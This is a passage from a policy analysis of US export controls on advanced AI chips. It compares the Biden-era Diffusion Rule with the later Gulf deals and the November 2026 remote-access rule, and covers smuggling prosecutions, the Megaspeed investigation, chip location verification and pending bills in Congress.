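Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, gave evidence on that point in the rule's favour. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to BIS that April, compared Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 910C, with Nvidia's GB200. The Huawei chip performed about 1.04 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt, half the GB200's 2.08 trillion. Anthropic also reported that only about 20% of Huawei's earlier 910B chips were made without defects, and that the software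 for Chinese chips was years behind.

According to the same filing, Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips for $16 billion before Washington restricted the H20, which was then legal to sell in China. If buyers in China wanted that many American chips, Chinese manufacturers probably had few good ones to spare for Brazil or Poland. Beijing could still have decided to supply some foreign customers for political reasons, even if that caused shortages at home. All these figures date from early 2025. They are good evidence against Glueck's prediction of an immediate loss of the market, but we can learn little from them about what Chinese companies could export at the end of 2026.

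Anthropic's main concern was where the most powerful data centres would be built. It wrote that the American share of world chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and feared that AI data centres would also be built abroad if foreign governments offered money and electricity. It warned that within three to five years the United States could depend on foreign data centres for part of its own computing. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* also said that cloud companies go where power is cheap and subsidies are generous, and that such places may not share American priorities. But CSIS considered it impractical to confine AI infrastructure to the United States, because demand for computing power was growing too fast.

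Anthropic also argued that there would not be enough chips and electrical equipment in the near term to build at full speed both at home and abroad. If so, Nvidia would have sold in Texas the chips it could not sell in Riyadh, and the caps would have cost American chipmakers little revenue at first. The losses would have come later, as foreign companies got used to other suppliers' chips and software. To address this longer-term risk, GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* recommended that Washington help pay for computing infrastructure abroad, train people to use American AI and sign trade agreements that favour American providers with strong security. Washington could do all of this under either tiers or deals.

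All of these companies had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips. Oracle, OpenAI and Microsoft all have interests in G42 or its campus, and all three can import chips into the UAE without a licence. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, does not have that approval. It described the supply of chips available to American AI developers as limited, and it would benefit if more chips stayed in the United States. These interests are a reason to give more weight to figures that others can check than to forecasts such as Oracle's 80%, but they do not make any of the arguments wrong.

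### Equal treatment

The three tiers offended governments that considered themselves friends of the United States. India and Israel complained about being left out of the favoured group, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, and Fortune (2025) listed Mexico, Switzerland and Poland among the close partners affected. Smith wrote that Beijing was exploiting the resentment by telling other countries that they could not rely on the United States but that China would give them what they needed (Semafor, 2025).

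The rule was difficult for the European Union because goods move freely among its members, but only some of them were in Tier 1. A German company that bought chips under the Tier 1 exception could have passed a server to a firm in Paris but not to one in Warsaw. EU officials worried about access to chips when BIS published the rule. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended moving the whole EU into Tier 1, because they saw little risk of smuggling there and thought shutting partners out would do serious diplomatic harm.

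BIS had not fully explained why it placed each country in its tier. Glueck observed that the two government threat assessments cited in the draft did not name Portugal as a country of concern, and did not mention the UAE or Saudi Arabia in connection with AI. The rule also had no procedure for moving a country from Tier 2 to Tier 1, which its defenders regarded as a flaw. Anthropic wanted countries with strong data centre security and technology controls to be able to move up. It proposed that countries at high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies. These countries would have to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

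Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also suggested a clearer path to a higher tier, a larger allocation for India and an end to the 7% limit on trusted American operators in each Tier 2 country. In return, they would have cut the purchases allowed without a licence from about 1,700 H100s a year to about 300. Microsoft's and Carnegie's versions of the rule would therefore have treated large American cloud companies fairly similarly, but differed much more in how they treated everyone else.

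When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, India, Switzerland and the excluded EU members had much less to complain about. Those countries did not have to invest in America or sign anything. The terms varied widely for countries that did need permission. Freifeld reported that the UAE is the only member of its new country group outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate their lists of sensitive goods. BIS made an exception for the UAE but not for Saudi Arabia, which also has money to invest and plans for enormous data centres.

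The UAE offered military help and a longer record of cooperation on export controls as well as money, so money alone does not explain who receives the best terms. But poorer countries have little chance of making a comparable offer. Under the Diffusion Rule, Kenya would have had the same basic cap as the UAE, 50,000 H100s, without promising to invest anything. That cap would have been of limited use to a country that could not afford to fill it, but it would have been available on published terms.

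Since 2026, the buyer's nationality has mattered about as much as the country the chips go to. In November, BIS imposed a licence requirement on Singapore and four other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, it excludes qualifying recipients with American headquarters or an American parent if the exporter reports the transaction. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore import chips into Singapore without a licence, while its Singaporean competitor has to apply for one. BIS made a similar distinction in the UAE between American companies and G42. The Diffusion Rule gave universal operators comparable advantages, but companies from Japan, Germany and the other Tier 1 countries could also have qualified.

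### Publication and consultation

Nvidia and Oracle both accused the Biden administration of writing its rule in secret. Oracle's Ken Glueck wrote that there had been no consultation or comment period. BIS did issue the rule in final form without first publishing a proposal, but it took comments afterwards, including a letter from Anthropic in April 2025.

The Trump administration has consulted no more widely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the UAE rule as final in July 2026 without first asking for comments, relying on an exemption in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The November rule took effect on the day it was published, with comments open until 19 January 2027. BIS said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the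 National Security Council. The act gives authority over export controls mainly to the Commerce Department, so it is unclear whose officials should explain the rule's details to Congress.

The larger difference is in what each policy made public. Anyone could read the Diffusion Rule's caps and security conditions and work out what a buyer was entitled to. The Commerce Department did not publish the conditions of the November 2025 authorisations, so outsiders cannot compare what G42 and Humain promised with what the Diffusion Rule would have required of national validated operators.

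### The GAO decision

Congress was also left out when BIS decided in May 2025 to stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule. BIS announced the decision in a press release and sent nothing to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject it through a special procedure. In November 2025 Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, asked GAO whether the announcement counted as a rule.

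In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, GAO agreed with the Commerce Department that the planned repeal in the press release was not yet a final action, because the department had not begun the formal steps to carry it out. But GAO found that the press release's order not to enforce the rule was a final action. The order applied to every exporter and was already in effect.

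The Commerce Department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion, and compared the announcement to earlier cases, including a Justice Department order to prosecute everyone who entered the country illegally. GAO replied that the immigration order had left people's legal obligations unchanged, while Commerce had suspended an entire set of licensing and reporting duties. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which undermined its argument because an internal decision about staffing or priorities would not have had such an effect.

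GAO did not consider whether dropping the Diffusion Rule was good policy, and its decision did not require BIS to start enforcing the rule. This left exporters uncertain, and the law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking transactions against the rule because it was still legally in effect and the government has five years to bring a case over a violation. If BIS had submitted the announcement to Congress, lawmakers could have passed a resolution against it, though the president could have vetoed the resolution. A successful resolution would also have barred BIS from issuing substantially the same policy again. The formal repeal in November 2026 brought the written regulations into line with BIS's practice, but only for exports made after the repeal.

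### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Warren has also accused the administration of favouring companies with financial ties to the president's family. After the UAE rule appeared in July 2026, she said that "the UAE royal behind G42 and MGX" had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company. She added that the administration was now giving chips to G42 without a licence and promising MGX favourable treatment, despite concerns that technology might reach China. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment.

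The text of the July rule confirms what Warren said about the treatment of the two companies. She alleges the purchase of the stake, and the suggestion that it influenced export policy is inferred from the timing and the people involved. Her quoted remarks contain no direct evidence of such influence. BIS gave other reasons for favouring the UAE, some of which, such as the country's role in the war with Iran, would have mattered to any administration. It gave no separate reason for singling out MGX.

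Uniform caps would have reduced the grounds for such suspicions, because BIS could not have raised one country's basic allocation without changing a published number. They would not have eliminated them, because officials under the Diffusion Rule would still have decided which governments' assurances justified a doubled cap and which companies deserved validated status. G42 would have had strong reasons to seek both.

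## Keeping chips and computing power from reaching China

A Chinese company that cannot legally import an advanced AI chip can try to have one smuggled in through another country. It can also rent computing power over the internet from chips in Malaysia. A separate risk is that spies could copy a valuable model from a data centre abroad, or an enemy could bomb the data centre. Country limits, security standards and agreements between governments work differently against each of these problems.

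The United States has also loosened its ban on chip sales to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The H200 performs as many operations per second as the H100. Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips stayed under the presumption of denial.

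### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. The best-known estimate for 2024 is between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports and other public evidence. If all the chips were H100s, the median would be nearly three times the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year cap for a country, and the low end would be a fifth of that cap. Since the estimate covers only 2024, it cannot show whether smuggling grew after Washington dropped the rule.

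Court cases provide firmer evidence about particular shipments but little about the total amount smuggled. In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars.

Three of the cases show how much the routes differ:

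- In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, which they had exported or tried to export using false paperwork.
- A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China by way of Malaysia and Thailand. According to the indictment, about 400 older A100 chips got through.
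- In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Supermicro. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that the defendants used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. The indictment did not charge Supermicro itself.

The Texas case rested on guilty pleas when the department announced it. The other two were allegations.

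### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia hardware and supplied computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company together. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments' joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

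The Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang*, reports that companies under investigation bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police investigated whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. In February 2026 they concluded that they lacked enough evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over those declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

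Reuters later obtained Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, as reported in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The contracts covered $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware that Washington restricts for China. The records do not show that any of it reached China or who used the computing power. Megaspeed has denied breaking the law.

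Some of the largest transactions were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One entry records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, under an agreement to supply computing power. At about $3.5 million each, the systems were probably complete racks. Nvidia's main Blackwell rack holds 72 chips, so the order would total about 31,700 chips, close to the 35,000 that G42 received permission to buy after months of talks between governments.

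On 23 November 2026, BIS added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Apex and Megaspeed, to its Entity List, which names companies that cannot receive US-controlled goods without a licence. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they would be involved in diversion (Telecompaper, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*). This is a much lower standard than a court would apply. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denied any diversion (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*).

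### Which licence rules applied

In the Florida and New York cases and the Megaspeed investigation, the chips went to or through countries where most buyers did not need an American licence.

| Destination | In practice before November 2026 | Under the Diffusion Rule, had BIS enforced it | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Licence required | Licence required, normally refused | Licence required; H200-class chips reviewed case by case |
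| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | No licence unless the buyer had a Chinese parent or the seller knew of a forbidden use | Licence above about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, with a national cap | Licence required, except for qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent |
| UAE | Licence required; exempt for listed recipients from July 2026 | Same as Singapore | Exempt for listed recipients |
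| Saudi Arabia | Licence required | Same as Singapore | Licence required |

This pattern fits the argument that smugglers choose countries where no licence is required, but it doesn't prove it, because Singapore and Malaysia are also large centres of the legal electronics trade and would appear in many cases anyway. The Texas case points the other way, because the law plainly forbade sending those chips to China without a licence and the exporters lied about them.

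Under the Diffusion Rule, an order like the one from Apex would have required someone to apply to BIS for a licence and identify the end user, or to obtain validated status for the data centre. Even at the rating of the earlier Blackwell chips, the 440 racks would come to about 1.27 billion TPP, well above the cap of 790 million for any one of the countries where Megaspeed had projects. But the rule would have come too late for the 2024 contracts, because companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. A smuggler could also have lied on the application or spread purchases among companies that concealed their common owner.

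A bilateral agreement could have dealt with a problem that no American rule can solve alone. Singapore says it "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". Its police can act only if someone breaks Singaporean law, for instance by lying to a supplier about where servers will go. By July 2026, prosecutors had charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud, and the authorities had seized or frozen more than S$56 million of assets, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026).

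The two governments also worked poorly together on Megaspeed. Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 and says it learned of American interest in the company only on the day of the joint inspection, 24 June. It has repeatedly asked Washington since July 2025 for help getting information from Supermicro, and says it has received little. A formal agreement could require both sides to share shipping records and give American inspectors regular access. But it would bind only the governments that sign it. Servers that passed through Singapore were in Malaysia soon afterwards, so Washington would need similar terms from every country along the route.

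### Renting chips from abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could in most cases rent advanced chips abroad without breaking American export rules. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Apex would have needed a licence to import Blackwell chips into Malaysia because its parent was Chinese, but renting the same chips from a company without a Chinese parent could be legal.

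The Diffusion Rule would have closed only part of this gap, because it let approved operators run finished models for outside customers. The November 2026 rule covers any use of the chips except recommendation systems in online shops and social media. It applies worldwide, so the UAE's agreement with Washington does not exempt data centres in Abu Dhabi.

BIS did not declare renting to be an export. It regulated the chips instead. As Morrison Foerster describe the control, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. In H100s, the threshold is:

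12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Only 200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or just under three full racks, reach the threshold. The Apex order would have been roughly a hundred times that size.

A threshold of 760 H100s allows ordinary business use but is too low for training a frontier model. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. The chips could still run existing models for many customers or train smaller ones.

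A Chinese company might try to stay below the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of several sites. BIS anticipated this and adds together "linked" data centres that share resources and balance work as one system. Sites with no such link each get their own limit. This leaves a real gap for running models, because a company can easily divide that work among sites. The gap matters less for training one large model, since the chips have to exchange data constantly.

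The control also depends on what the seller or operator knows. BIS expects companies to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, according to a passage Johnson quotes from the rule. A Chinese developer that rents through an intermediary in a third country will be harder to detect than one that rents directly.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Because the chips have already arrived, BIS's clearest threat is to withhold future ones. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind "contestable".

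The exclusion for American companies in Malaysia and the four other newly restricted countries depends on monthly reports, and does not cover data centres that serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that Commerce will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. So the new rule sets uniform prohibitions, but leaves a lot of room for bargaining with individual governments over how they enforce them.

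### The dispute over the Gulf

Critics of the Gulf deals worry about who will use the data centres and how much of the world's computing power they will hold. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42 because of its Chinese connections. His successor, John Moolenaar, also a Republican, warned in May 2025 that new chip deals with Gulf states, made without a general rule to replace the old one, would give Beijing an opening.

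In *The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy* (2024), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued that American technology could leak to China through the Gulf and that hosting frontier data centres would give Gulf rulers influence over the United States. But he also warned that refusing them chips could push them towards Chinese suppliers.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI when the deals were announced, thought critics exaggerated the danger of smuggling. A rack of modern AI servers weighs well over a tonne, and he said an inspector could simply visit a data centre and count them. This is a good answer for a campus like the one in Abu Dhabi, where thousands of racks would be hard to remove unnoticed. Inspectors may also need to check that the machines work, given the allegation about dummy servers in the New York case.

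Counting racks does not reveal who is using them. The UAE deal is meant to address this through limits on who may use the campus, customer checks and a monitoring system that G42 has promised. These measures go beyond what an ordinary Tier 2 licence holder would have had to accept, though a validated operator would also have had to report its customers. None of the three prosecutions described above concerned chips sold to G42 or Humain, but this is only weak evidence that the safeguards work, because most of the chips planned for the Gulf have yet to arrive.

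Model theft requires different protection. It is not public whether G42 must guard model weights as closely as the Diffusion Rule would have required. The rule's general control on weights is gone, but the government can still restrict particular models, as it did in mid-2026 when it temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities.

The war with Iran showed that foreign data centres can also be military targets. In early March 2026, Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting caused more damage. These were ordinary cloud facilities, much smaller than the planned campus.

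Neither approach to export licensing would have stopped the drones. The Diffusion Rule's limit of 7% per country would have kept any one American company from putting too much of its computing power within range of the same enemy. The May 2025 deal instead concentrated computing power on one campus, though officials may yet spread out the later phases. Unlike a licence rule, a deal can include air defence. But BIS gave the UAE easier access partly as a reward for helping against Iran, whose drones could reach the data centres.

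### Locating chips and inspecting buyers

Some proposals would help under either tiers or deals. The most discussed is location verification, in which a trusted server sends a message to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the secret key that identifies the chip.

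Location checks on chips would have helped Singapore's police, who were trying to find out whether servers had left Malaysia. They would not prevent remote access, since a rented chip is still where its owner said it would be. Someone would also have to investigate whenever a chip stopped responding, which may mean only that it has broken.

BIS has few people for that work. Grunewald and Fist noted in 2025 that it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. More inspectors would make national caps easier to enforce and let Washington check the promises governments make in bilateral deals. BIS also needs them because, under the November rule, it has to process licences for five more countries and find out whom data centres serve.

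Congress has been considering four bills, summarised in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*:

| Bill | Main provisions | Progress by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Stronger tracking of advanced chips; companies must report suspected misuse; Commerce must study further safeguards | Passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extends export control authority to cloud access | Passed the House |
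| AI OVERWATCH Act | Writes limits on sales to adversaries into law; eases exports to trusted allies under strict security conditions | Before Congress |
| MATCH Act | Closes gaps in controls on chipmaking equipment and presses allies to adopt similar ones | Before Congress |

The Remote Access Security Act would still matter after the November rule because it would let BIS regulate the rental of computing power itself, including from a data centre that needs no more American chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act comes closest to restoring tiers, because it would separate trusted allies from adversaries by law.

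Nvidia has objected to building controls into its chips. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), by its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would give hackers a target and damage trust in American technology. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say so publicly, because Chinese regulators had just summoned it over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Reber's argument is strong against a remote off switch but weaker against a location check, which only requires the chip to answer a message. Nvidia has since developed optional software that lets data centre owners check where their chips are, and the remaining disagreement is largely about whether the law should make such checks compulsory. Nvidia's position may not change soon, because the company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned, according to AsiaOne.

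The Megaspeed affair gave the bills new momentum. Hancock reports that in mid-November 2026 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged Congress to pass them, and Moolenaar called for chip controls in the annual defence policy bill. None of the four bills had become law by then.
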